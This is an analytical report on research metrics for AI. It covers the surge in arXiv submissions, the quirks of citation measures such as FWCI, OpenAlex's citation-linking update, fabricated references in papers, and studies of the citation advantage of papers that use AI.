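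Contaldi avoids the detection problem by using only counts and author lists. Between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots became common, the number of papers outside computer science grew at about its historical rate of 8% a year. Growth then sped up sharply around February 2026, a few months after the release of models that could carry out long research tasks on their own. From December 2025 to September 2026, the count was 17% above trend.

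Mathematics changed most. Its monthly count, excluding papers that also had a computer science category, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The number of papers with a single author rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, as one would expect if AI were doing work that used to need a collaborator. The evidence is circumstantial, since Contaldi can't tell which papers involved AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would double the output of mathematics in a year. Contaldi's own paper is an example of how much faster some research has become. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the project would otherwise have taken at least a week.

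The AI categories show no such jump, and cs.CL fell well below its trend. Language models may still have had an effect there. The trend for cs.AI and cs.CL was already about 45% a year, so just staying on it would have required very rapid growth. Language models may also have contributed to that trend, since computer scientists were using them heavily by 2024. Counts alone can't separate that contribution from the growth of AI research.

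The surge in publishing in other fields also affects AI's share of all papers. If mathematicians double their output, that share falls even if AI researchers publish as much as before.

An increase in papers does not necessarily mean an increase in good ones. Kusumegi and colleagues examined all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. More complex prose tended to go with better reviews for papers written without a language model, but with worse reviews for papers written with one. 闻乐 reports that arXiv has complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which split one study into several that are each counted separately.

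Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month, including rejected ones. The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October 2026, roughly 50% more than in October 2025. Contaldi's figures for mathematics suggest that this is partly because the limit affects only a minority of papers. In September, only 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, and a co-author can submit some of those. About two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors, which a per-person limit hardly affects.

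Other rules may lower the counts for AI in particular. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that arXiv's computer science section now expects proof of peer review for survey articles and position papers. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months starting in November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A chart of AI papers on SocArXiv would show a sharp drop that winter, even though its moderators were struggling with too many AI submissions.

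## Citation measures and what they show about AI research

A publication count gives a paper that nobody reads the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer. Citations are usually used to distinguish such papers, on the assumption that researchers cite the work they build on. The simplest measure is the raw citation count, which favours older papers because they have had more time to be cited. It also favours papers in fields where reference lists are long.

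### Citation windows and field averages

A fixed citation window counts only the citations a paper receives within a set number of years, which is the same for every paper. In SciVal, Elsevier's research analysis tool, the window covers the publication year and the three years after it, according to Macquarie University. As of early December 2026, the latest papers with a complete window are therefore from 2022, and nearly all of those came out before ChatGPT.

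SciVal uses this window to calculate field-weighted citation impact (FWCI), which also corrects for differences between fields:

FWCI = citations received / citations expected

A paper's field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) is its number of citations divided by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, so a score of 1 is average. Suppose a paper has 30 citations and similar papers average 12. Its FWCI is 30/12, or 2.5. If the database has separate records for the conference version, with 18 of the citations, and the preprint, with the other 12, the conference version's score is only 1.5, measured against the same average. If the database instead keeps one record but puts the paper in a field where the average is 24, the score is 1.25.

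| | Citations on the conference record | Expected | FWCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record, original field | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Citations split with the preprint | 18 | 12 | 1.5 |
| One record, other field | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Split citations and other field | 18 | 24 | 0.75 |

The same research can therefore score well above average or below it. Both problems are common in AI.

OpenAlex calculates its own FWCI and uses subfields to decide which papers are similar. In *Adoption of OpenAlex FwCI*, a user compared OpenAlex with SciVal and found that OpenAlex's average scores were 1.5 to 1.7 times as high. The papers had about the same number of citations in both tools, so the user attributed the gap to their different field classifications. FWCIs from the two tools therefore aren't comparable. In *Issues with OA FWCI and citation percentiles*, de Zwaan (2025) tried to recalculate OpenAlex's scores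 for one subfield's journal articles from 2018 and couldn't reproduce them.

A score of 1 is also well above what a typical paper gets. In *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, Smyth and Cunningham (2025) divided the citation count of each of nearly 17 million journal articles by the average for its field and year. The median for ordinary research papers was 0.44, because a few papers with very high citation counts raise the average.

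One remedy is to replace each citation count c with ln(1 + c) before averaging. In a field of five papers with 0, 1, 2, 7 and 90 citations, the average is 20, so the paper with 7 citations scores 7/20 = 0.35 even though it is the second most cited. With logarithms, the average is 1.68 and the same paper's value is 2.08, so it scores 2.08/1.68 = 1.24.

Another remedy is to count only the most-cited papers. Suppose a field has 2,000 papers from one year, so 200 of them are in the top 10% by citations. If a country has 400 of the papers and 60 of them are in the top 10%, its top 10% share is 15%, compared with an expected 10%. The country also has 30% of the field's top papers, though it has only 20% of all the field's papers. If one of those 60 papers became world-famous, the country's average citations per paper would jump, but its top 10% share wouldn't change. A top 1% share works the same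 way but is based on a tenth as many papers, so it varies more by chance.

Elsevier's help page *What is Field-weighted Citation Impact (FWCI)* notes that a paper can be in a high citation percentile compared with everything published that year and still have an FWCI below 1. This can happen to an AI paper if other papers in its subfield have even more citations.

### Countries in the AI Index

For 2024, Stanford HAI credits China with 20.6% of all citations to AI papers, Europe with 19.5% and the United States with 12.6%. China also publishes the most papers, which partly explains its lead in citations. Dividing each region's citation share by its publication share gives about 1.2 for China, 1.8 for Europe and 1.7 for the United States. On average, American and European papers therefore receive roughly one and a half times as many citations as Chinese ones.

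These ratios are rough because nearly two-fifths of the papers have no known country. The text also does not specify whether the shares refer to citations received by papers from 2024 or to citations made in that year. The chart referenced for the citation shares shows publications by region instead.

Stanford HAI also uses OpenAlex to list the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. A paper with authors from several countries counts once for each country.

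| Papers in the yearly top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| Total for the ten leading countries and territories | 144 | 128 | 119 | 155 |

Between 2021 and 2024, the United States lost 18 papers from the top 100, which is probably a real decline, while China gained 8, which may be due to chance. If chance decided which of many good papers reached the top 100, a count of around 40 would typically differ by about 7 between two years. International collaboration seems to have increased in the 2024 list, since the ten leading places together had 155 credits, up from 119 the year before. China's share of those credits fell slightly, from 29% to 26%.

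China leads in total citations, the United States leads in the top 100, and Europe has a slight edge in citations per paper. Average citations and counts of top-cited papers can rank countries differently. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B have 100 papers each. Every paper from A has 20 citations, while 98 of B's papers have 5 and two have 500. A has the higher average (20 compared with 14.9), but B has the two papers that would make a top list. The 100 papers on the AI Index list equal only about 0.04% of the 258,000 it counts for 2024, so a country with a few exceptional laboratories can do well on the list even if most of its research attracts little attention.

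Total citations, by contrast, increase with the number of papers, possibly for two reasons. More papers can collect more citations, and they also contain more references. Stanford HAI reports that patents mostly cite other patents from the same country. If this is also true of papers, even to a lesser extent, researchers in a country that publishes more will receive more citations from each other.

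Elite measures don't all favour the United States either. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* tracks where NeurIPS authors work. In 2022, 46% worked in the United States and 27% in China. By 2025, China had 41% and the United States 34%. The 2025 figures come from more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. This measure reflects changes sooner than the top 100 does, because citations take time to accumulate. However, it doesn't account for how influential each accepted paper is, and papers with many authors count for more.

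Papers written only by company researchers fell from 17 of the top 100 in 2021 to 6 in 2024. Companies were still no less important to AI, since they released nearly all the notable models of 2025. Some of their researchers still reach the top 100 by working with universities. Google researchers contributed to seven of the top papers from 2024, more than the six written by companies alone. Companies also publish less about their best systems than they used to.

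### Papers funded by companies

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025) compares papers by who funded them. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, but not NeurIPS, which was missing from the version of Scopus used. Scopus extracts funders' names mainly from the acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas sorted these funders by hand and with name-matching software, and identified 3,136 as companies. Despite the title, they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, so the group isn't limited to the largest technology companies.

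The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. These papers had far more citations than the others:

| Funding, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

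The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers, which exaggerates the difference between groups of different sizes.

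Suppose a group has N papers and Nk/c of them have at least c citations, where k is a constant. The group's h5-index is the h for which h = Nk/h, so h = √(Nk). If a group has four times as many papers with the same pattern of citations, its h5-index only doubles, so its h5-index as a percentage of its papers halves. Group size alone would then make the company percentage about 2.3 times as high as the percentage for public and non-profit funding, but the actual ratio is 3.4.

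The medians don't have this problem, and they show a clear advantage for company funding, but they don't show that the funding caused it. Companies may choose to fund researchers who are already well known, and they produce software that other researchers need to cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's machine learning library. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so it would be only 1.8%.

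The group of papers without recorded funding is hard to interpret because company researchers might not thank their employer in the acknowledgements, and their papers would then count as unfunded.

To measure whom AI researchers prefer to cite, Gnewuch and Ruas introduced the Citation Preference Ratio:

ratio = citations a group receives / (all citations × the group's share of papers)

If company-funded papers are 10% of all papers and receive 13% of citations, their ratio is 1.3. The ratio for company-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. The ratio for unfunded papers was even higher until 2022, although they had by far the fewest citations in the table, possibly because the ratio included citations to older papers, many of which have no funding on record.

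The evidence for insularity is weaker than the full title of the study suggests. In company-funded papers, the share of citations that went to other company-funded papers was two percentage points above the average across the three groups. But papers in all three groups disproportionately cited papers from their own group, and company-funded papers did so least. Company-funded papers also showed only a slight preference for recent work. Their average reference was 4.79 years old, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

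### OpenAlex's 444 million new citations

On 16 November 2026, the number of citations in OpenAlex rose by 444 million, or about 15%, from 3.04 billion to 3.48 billion. The increase came from OpenAlex finding links it had been missing, not from researchers citing more papers (Meyer, 2026, *444 million new citations*).

A reference that includes a DOI is easy to link. For references without one, OpenAlex used to require the same title, the same first author and a publication year no more than one year out, so a typing error in the title was enough to lose the link. When OpenAlex rebuilt its software in 2025, it stopped applying this rule to new references, and for more than a year it didn't link any new reference without an identifier.

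The new software searches OpenAlex for the 30 works most similar to a reference. It compares the authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages of each one with those in the reference, and a small language model decides the close calls. If the match is still doubtful, OpenAlex leaves the reference unlinked. In a check of about 113,000 references, the share that OpenAlex had linked changed as follows, counting only references to works in its database:

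| Type of citing work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 78% | 89% |
| Conference papers | 63% | 84% |
| Theses, reports and preprints | 37% | 77% |
| Books and chapters | 51% | 69% |
| All | 67% | 84% |

About 92% of all links are correct, the same as before. Most of the wrong ones are old links from Microsoft Academic Graph, which OpenAlex plans to replace.

AI papers gain more from this than papers in most fields, because many are preprints or conference papers, and some lack a DOI. An AI paper cited by 100 journal articles, 100 conference papers and 100 preprints would have had 78 + 63 + 37 = 178 recorded citations at the old rates and 89 + 84 + 77 = 250 at the new ones, an increase of 40%. A medical paper cited by 300 journal articles would have gone from 234 to 267, an increase of 14%.

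Comparing a count from October with one from December would therefore show rapid growth in citations to AI research that may not have happened. Meyer warns users not to compare figures from before and after the change. The change can also distort FWCI. If a paper's citations rise by 14%, from 30 to 34.2, but its field's average rises by 40%, from 12 to 16.8, its FWCI falls from 2.5 to 2.0. It is safest to download all the data again and recalculate the whole series.

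The AI Index came out before the update, so its citation shares and top 100 lists use the incomplete links. The latest papers were probably affected most, since most references to them date from when OpenAlex linked only by identifier. Nobody has published new lists, and the country figures could rise or fall if recalculated.

### Delay, fashion and use without citation

Even with complete links, citations would lag behind publication. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers most often cite work from two years earlier. Papers from 2025 should therefore receive the most citations in 2027, and any ranking of them made now will favour those that came out in January or became popular quickly.

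Citations also depend on how many people work on a subject. Li and colleagues compared five AI subfields and found that computer vision had the highest citation impact. Suppose vision papers average 20 citations and information retrieval papers average 10. If a database treats them as one field with equal numbers of each, the expected number is 15, so an average vision paper scores 20/15, or 1.33, and an average retrieval paper scores 10/15, or 0.67. A country that specialises in vision would then appear to do better research than one that specialises in retrieval.

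Review papers also have an advantage because they are convenient to cite for a whole topic. In Smyth and Cunningham's data, the median score was 0.66 for narrative reviews and 0.90 for systematic reviews, compared with 0.44 for ordinary papers. They mention a list of the 50 most-cited reviews from 2013 to 2017, which is headed by the 2015 deep learning review in *Nature*. Some citations to reviews would otherwise have gone to the original research. FWCI compares reviews with other reviews, but only if the database labels them as reviews. Smyth and Cunningham found Semantic Scholar's labels too unreliable to use alone.

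The advantage of systematic reviews has shrunk as their numbers have grown. Between 2000 and 2024, the number published each year increased 40-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for ordinary papers. The median score of systematic reviews fell from 1.04 in 2000–2009 to 0.86 in 2015–2024.

Some of the most influential work in AI receives few citations or none. OpenAI announced ChatGPT on its website instead of in a paper, and OpenAlex counts references to a company's web page only if it indexes that page. Many researchers use chatbots to write code or edit text without citing anything. Papers also stop citing older ideas once they become common knowledge. For example, papers that use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, rarely cite the work that introduced it.

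### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes invent references to papers that don't exist, and authors who don't check these references include them in their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references among 111 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a medical archive. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

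Some real references always fail to match, for example because of misspelled titles, so the team used the failure rate from before chatbots were common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The team estimates that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Computer science had one of the higher rates.

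Audits of AI conferences looked for individual fabricated references instead of estimating an excess. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the language conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference, and a manual check found fabricated references in 295 of them. The share of all papers with a confirmed case rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025.

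These figures are minimums, because the software checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the language conferences. But nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms, so an audit without hand checks could greatly overstate the problem.

Other audits found lower rates or used smaller samples. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found that at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those accepted, had fabricated references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports 38 across the 2025 proceedings of four computer science conferences. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 AI survey papers and found 13 likely fabrications, 11 of them in two papers. Most of the 13 were in papers from which an earlier version of the audit had extracted no references.

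Estimates of how many medical papers contain fabricated references differ widely. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a study led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The study found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The 2025 figure is about 0.2% of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues' method implies that the share of PubMed Central papers with such references rose by at least 1.4 percentage points. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors, so it probably excluded cases that Zhao and colleagues' method counts. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

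References to invented papers probably have little direct effect on citation counts. An invented paper normally has no database record, so citing it doesn't raise anyone's count unless the database wrongly matches the reference to a real paper with a similar title.

Language models may also steer citations towards well-known authors, a less visible effect that may matter more. Real authors named in fabricated references tend to be well known already, with 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in the same papers also favour prominent authors. If language models choose more of the references that researchers use, famous papers will gain citations partly because the models suggest them.

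### Citations and expert judgment

Many people use citations to measure research quality. *Is OpenAlex suitable for research quality evaluation* (Thelwall and Jiang, 2025) tested whether 32 citation measures agree with expert judgement, using 97,816 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in 2021. Experts had scored the articles, but the organisers destroyed the individual scores, so Thelwall and Jiang had ChatGPT score each article five times from its title and abstract, and averaged the results. They also compared the measures with the average expert score of the department that submitted each article.

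On average across fields, every measure rose with quality on both tests. Surprisingly, raw citation counts did about as well as the best field-weighted scores, and better when articles were compared only with others from the same year. Thelwall and Jiang suggest that the databases may sort papers into fields badly, or that experts may think more highly of work in heavily cited specialties. In the second case, dividing by the field average would remove a real difference in quality.

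The test gives weak support for using raw citation counts in AI. ChatGPT's scores may reflect how famous a paper is, which would make them agree with citations. Computer science was also one of four subjects where the measures varied too much to show a clear pattern, and the test left out conference papers.

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compares conference review scores with citations per month for accepted papers from before 2024. The correlation was positive but weak at most conferences and negligible at NeurIPS. Leaving out rejected papers makes a weak correlation more likely because it narrows the range of review scores.

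Missing citations can also hide a relationship. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) first found, in March 2026, a correlation of only 0.189 between human review scores and citations for papers submitted to ICLR. Repeating the analysis with Semantic Scholar data from August gave much stronger correlations. The earlier source had not fully indexed recent papers.

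Reviewers seem to be worse at spotting papers that change the direction of research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) identifies such papers by following chains of citations among ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, and reports that review scores were essentially unrelated to this kind of influence. It suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. The analysis covers only citations within ICLR, so it would miss a paper that changed robotics or medicine.

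Review scores are unreliable, so a weak correlation between them and citations doesn't necessarily mean that citations are a poor measure. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between quality and citations is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for review scores and 0.9 for citation counts, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.3. Averaging over many papers reduces this noise, so citations are safer for comparing large groups than for judging single papers. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects a whole group, such as missing links to conference papers.

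## The influence of AI on other sciences, measured by citations

Citations can show AI's influence on other sciences in two ways. Papers in other fields may cite AI research, which suggests that their authors drew on it. Papers that use AI may also get more citations than similar papers that don't, which suggests that other researchers find them useful, or at least notice them. One can happen without the other. For example, if a biologist counts cells with a neural network and cites only the software manual, no AI paper gains a citation, but the biologist's paper may still be cited often.

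### The AI reference share

The simplest measure of how much a paper draws on AI research is its AI reference share:

AI reference share = references to AI papers / all references

*Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) measures the share of a paper's references that are to AI papers. A paper with 40 references, 4 of them to AI papers, has a share of 10%. The study covers 12.8 million papers outside computer science, published from 2000 to 2024 by 360 institutions with a record of AI research. Only 9.3% of the papers cited any AI paper, and the average share across all the papers was 0.8%. Among the papers that did cite AI, the average was therefore about 9%.

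A paper counts as AI here if its primary OpenAlex topic is in the AI subfield. Under OpenAlex's old classification, that subfield had 77 topics, including "Seismology and Earthquake Studies" and "Solar Radiation and Photovoltaics". A geology paper that cited an earthquake study could therefore count as citing AI, which may help explain why geology had the second-highest share of papers that cite AI, after mathematics. Medicine's share was much lower, possibly because OpenAlex puts computer vision in a separate subfield, so a radiology paper that cited only image recognition research would not count as citing AI.

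Tan and colleagues then estimated how a paper's citations over five years vary with its AI references. They held constant the publication year, field, document type, number of references, team size, number of institutions and the first author's h-index (like the h5-index, but without the five-year limit). In their main model, citing AI multiplies a paper's expected citations by

e^(0.032 + 0.571 × AI reference share)

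A paper with 10% of its references to AI papers gets about 9% more citations than a similar paper with no AI references (e^0.089 ≈ 1.09). In a version of the model that lets this advantage level off, it peaks when about 56% of the references are to AI papers and then shrinks.

Much of this advantage probably comes from a few highly cited papers. When Tan and colleagues used the logarithm of citations, which gives those papers less weight, a 10% share was associated with an increase of only about 1.5%.

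The results also differ by field. A higher AI reference share goes with more citations in many fields, but with fewer in engineering, economics and materials science. In engineering, papers that cite any AI research still get more citations than those that cite none.

The differences by career stage and institution are small. The percentages below are calculated from the model's coefficients. "Career" is the time since the first author's first paper. Institutions are ranked by their strength in AI research, with about a quarter of the papers in each group.

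| Group | Citing any AI paper | Each 10 points of AI reference share | Total at a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career of 0–5 years | −1.4% | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| Career of 6–17 years | +0.1% | +4.9% | +5.0% |
| Career of 18–50 years | +0.9% | +4.6% | +5.5% |
| Weakest institutions in AI | +0.3% | +4.7% | +5.1% |
| Second quarter | +2.2% | +6.9% | +9.2% |
| Third quarter | +4.1% | +5.4% | +9.7% |
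| Strongest institutions in AI | +4.8% | +5.1% | +10.2% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that senior authors benefit more than junior authors from citing AI at all, but that junior authors benefit more from citing it heavily. They suggest that an established scientist needs only a few AI references to show they are keeping up, whereas a newcomer has to show real expertise. But junior authors benefit more only when the share of AI references exceeds about 24%, which is far above the average.

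They also conclude that institutions in the middle of the AI ranking gain the most. These institutions do gain the most from each additional 10 points, but at a share of 10% the strongest institutions have the largest total advantage, and the second quarter overtakes them only above about 15%. The evidence for any difference in the gain per 10 points is also weak, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.17 for the second quarter against the strongest quarter.

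The pattern may arise because papers from different institutions reach different readers. Papers from the strongest institutions more often get their citations from AI research, while those from the third quarter of institutions get them from the widest range of subfields. When Tan and colleagues added this range to the model, the middle groups' lead over the strongest institutions shrank by 24% to 30%. However, the range depends on who cites a paper after publication, so this result can't show what caused the difference.

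### Influence that references miss

Many papers use AI without citing AI research. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of papers that report AI methods cite at least one computer science paper, compared with less than 30% of other papers. About a quarter of the AI-using papers therefore cite no computer science, and most of these probably have an AI reference share of zero.

AI research can also influence a field indirectly. Suppose a biologist adapts an AI method to proteins, and later biologists cite that paper instead of the original AI research. To measure this, Tan and colleagues looked at later papers that cite the biologist's paper, its AI sources or both:

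displacement = (papers citing only the biologist's paper − papers citing both) / all of these papers

If 30 papers cite only the biologist's paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the AI sources, the score is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. The averages for the four groups of institutions were close to zero, from −0.021 for the weakest in AI to 0.011 for the strongest. Even a popular biology paper can hardly score high on this measure, because the famous AI papers it cites have so many other citations.

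Earlier studies looked at citations between AI and other fields. In 2023, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* reported that papers mentioning AI terms got a larger share of their citations from outside their own field than other papers did.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) looked at research on making AI decisions understandable to people. Biology papers on this subject got a relatively large share of their citations from papers on other subjects, while philosophy papers got more of theirs from other papers on explainable AI. A short list of philosophy papers received 32% of all citations that computer scientists in this area made to philosophy. A large number of citations between two fields may therefore reflect a few famous works rather than a broad exchange of ideas.

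In neuroscience, the papers that cite AI-related work have not ranged very widely across the field's topics, according to *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025). From the 1970s to the 1990s, periods of narrow and wide spread alternated.

Hao and colleagues found that AI-using papers in the natural sciences get more citations from papers that don't use AI than from papers that do. They take this as evidence that AI research isn't isolated, but AI-using papers make up only 0.75% of their data. Even if AI-using papers accounted for only 40% of the citations, that would be about 50 times their share of the data.

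### The citation advantage of AI-using papers

In six natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI got 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. The figure comes from 27.4 million papers with complete reference records, and the pattern held when they excluded reviews and similar publications.

The difference in citations is largest among the most cited papers, and a typical AI-using paper doesn't get twice as many. The number of citations at the top 1% mark was 152% higher for AI-using papers, and at the top 5% mark it was 48% higher. The proportion of papers with fewer than three citations a year was only 2.5% lower for AI-using papers.

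The 98.7% figure comes from comparing papers of the same age, apparently without holding publication year constant. Most papers that use AI are recent, and recent papers tend to collect citations faster because there are more new papers to cite them. Hao and colleagues found a citation advantage in each of three eras, but the first era runs from 1980 to 2014, which is long enough for the same problem to arise.

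The citation advantage of AI-using papers seems to last. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, another method that started small and spread to many fields. Nanotechnology papers eventually fell back to the same citation level as other papers, while AI-using papers stayed ahead. But AI-using papers had lower disruption scores. A paper's disruption score is high when later papers cite it without citing its references, so by this measure AI-using papers tend to extend existing research rather than replace it.

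### The careers of scientists who use AI

The citation gap between those who use AI and those who don't is larger per scientist than per paper. According to Hao and colleagues, scientists who adopt AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and get 4.84 times as many citations. That works out to about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so most of the gap between scientists comes from writing more papers.

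Part of the gap in output may be a result of how the study defines adopters. A scientist counts as an adopter after publishing a single AI-using paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose half of all scientists write 5 papers in their careers and the other half write 50, and every paper has a 1% chance of using AI:

| | 5 papers | 50 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one AI-using paper | 4.9% | 39.5% |
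| Share of all adopters | 11% | 89% |
| Share of all non-adopters | 61% | 39% |

The average adopter would have written 45 papers and the average non-adopter 22.5, so adopters would appear twice as productive even though AI had no effect. When Hao and colleagues looked only at scientists who had published every year for at least five years, the ratios of adopters to non-adopters fell to 2.40 for papers and 3.88 for citations.

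They also report that junior scientists who used AI became team leaders, defined as the last author of a paper, after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. But the analysis leaves out junior scientists who were still publishing after 2022 and hadn't yet led a team. Someone who started in 2017 therefore counts only if they became a leader or left research within a few years, while someone who started in 1990 could take 20 years to become a leader and still count. AI users probably started later on average, so their wait would look shorter even if AI made no difference.

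To test whether successful scientists were simply more likely to adopt AI, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts over their first three years. By the tenth year, the adopters were getting 24% more citations a year. In another comparison, of scientists with similar early output, adopters were publishing 10% more papers.

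These gaps are far smaller than the unadjusted ones, which were 384% for citations and 202% for papers. Differences that already existed early in people's careers may therefore explain much of the unadjusted gaps. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the remaining advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully identify the causal link.

### Two other studies from 2026

Ding and colleagues compared their AI papers, which include computer science papers, with 430,165 papers from a random sample of other research. The AI papers were 8.9 percentage points more likely to be among the 10% most cited in their field and year based on three years of citations, and 9.6 points more likely based on ten.

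Without adjustment, the ten-year gap was about 4 points, with 30.2% of AI papers and 26.1% of other papers in the top group. Both figures are well above 10% because the sample excluded papers with missing data, which tend to have fewer citations, but the ranking included them. The gap more than doubled once Ding and colleagues accounted for the number of references, authors, institutions and countries, the type of venue, and the field and year. This is presumably because AI papers more often have features associated with fewer citations, such as publication at a conference.

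Papers that adapt an AI model to a new problem had the largest three-year advantage, at 12.0 points, compared with 8.4 points for papers that develop new AI methods and 7.5 for papers that apply an existing model unchanged.

The study also measured creativity by combining a paper's citations with its novelty. AI papers were 4.8 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, depending on the measure, though the abstract gives a range of 5.5 to 10.2. The higher figures come from counting a paper as novel if it cites journals that are rarely cited together. A biologist who applies an image recognition model will usually cite both biology and computer vision, so the paper scores as novel almost automatically, as Ding and colleagues point out. The advantage was smaller when novelty meant introducing a phrase that later papers reused.

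Castro-Torres and colleagues used a lower threshold for success, at least one citation within three years. They compared papers in 46 fields after adjusting for publication type, period and language. In nearly every field, papers whose abstracts reported AI methods were the most likely to be cited, usually by more than 20 percentage points over papers that reported no methods at all. These papers were also more likely to have seven or more citations, with a few exceptions in the physical sciences and engineering.

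| Study | What it compares | What it holds constant | Advantage for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Papers' citations per year | Age of the paper | 98.7% |
| Hao and colleagues | Scientists' citations per year | Nothing | 384% |
| Hao and colleagues | Scientists' citations in their tenth year | Citations in the first three years | 24% |
| Ding and colleagues | Chance of being in the top 10% after three years | Field, year, venue type, team and references | 8.9 points |
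| Castro-Torres and colleagues | Chance of any citation within three years | Field, period, publication type and language | Positive in nearly every field |
| Tan and colleagues | Five-year citations of papers that cite AI | Field, year, document type, team, references and first author's h-index | 9% at a share of 10% |

All of these studies find a citation advantage, but the researchers disagree about what it means. Hao and colleagues describe a real benefit to individual scientists alongside a narrowing of science as a whole. Castro-Torres and colleagues also found less variety among papers that use AI: in most fields, the share of papers in the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher for these papers. But their abstract calls the citation advantage "unwarranted", which their analysis can't support because it doesn't measure the quality of papers. In their conclusion, they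 say only that it's unclear whether the gap is justified.

Their strongest reason for doubt is that journals retract AI-using papers more often in many fields. In dentistry, for example, the retraction rate was 0.92 per 1,000 AI-using papers and 0.44 per 1,000 others, and in education the gap was 12.3 per 1,000. AI-using papers had the highest rate in every field of the social sciences and humanities, but in only 4 of 17 fields in the physical sciences and engineering. The pattern also held among papers with at least one citation, so greater visibility doesn't fully explain it. But retractions are too rare for us to learn much from them about the average AI-using paper.

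### Why adopters may differ from other scientists

Well-funded or ambitious teams may adopt AI sooner than others, and they might have got more citations anyway. Suppose papers from well-funded labs average 30 citations and papers from other labs average 10, whether or not they use AI. Each type of lab writes 1,000 papers, and AI is used in half of those from well-funded labs and a tenth of the rest:

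- AI-using papers: (500 × 30 + 100 × 10) / 600 = 26.7 citations
- Other papers: (500 × 30 + 900 × 10) / 1,400 = 17.1 citations

Papers that use AI get 56% more citations, although using AI has no effect on that number. Comparing papers only with others from labs with the same funding would remove the gap.

Matching accounts only for characteristics that the researchers can measure. Two scientists with equal citations after three years may still differ in ambition, programming skill or the quality of their supervisor. They may also work in different specialties, one of which is about to become popular.

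Some evidence fits this explanation. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* found that papers mentioning AI terms tended to have a larger citation advantage in fields that used AI less. If only a few teams in a field use AI, they are probably unusual in other ways. But AI could also be more useful, or attract more attention, where it is rare.

Fixed effects can also remove differences, by limiting the comparison to papers within the same group. With a fixed effect for each field, a chemistry paper is compared only with other chemistry papers. This works less well if the fields are broad. Ding and colleagues used seven fields, one of which covers all of medicine, so an AI paper on medical imaging could look successful only because imaging papers get more citations than nursing papers.

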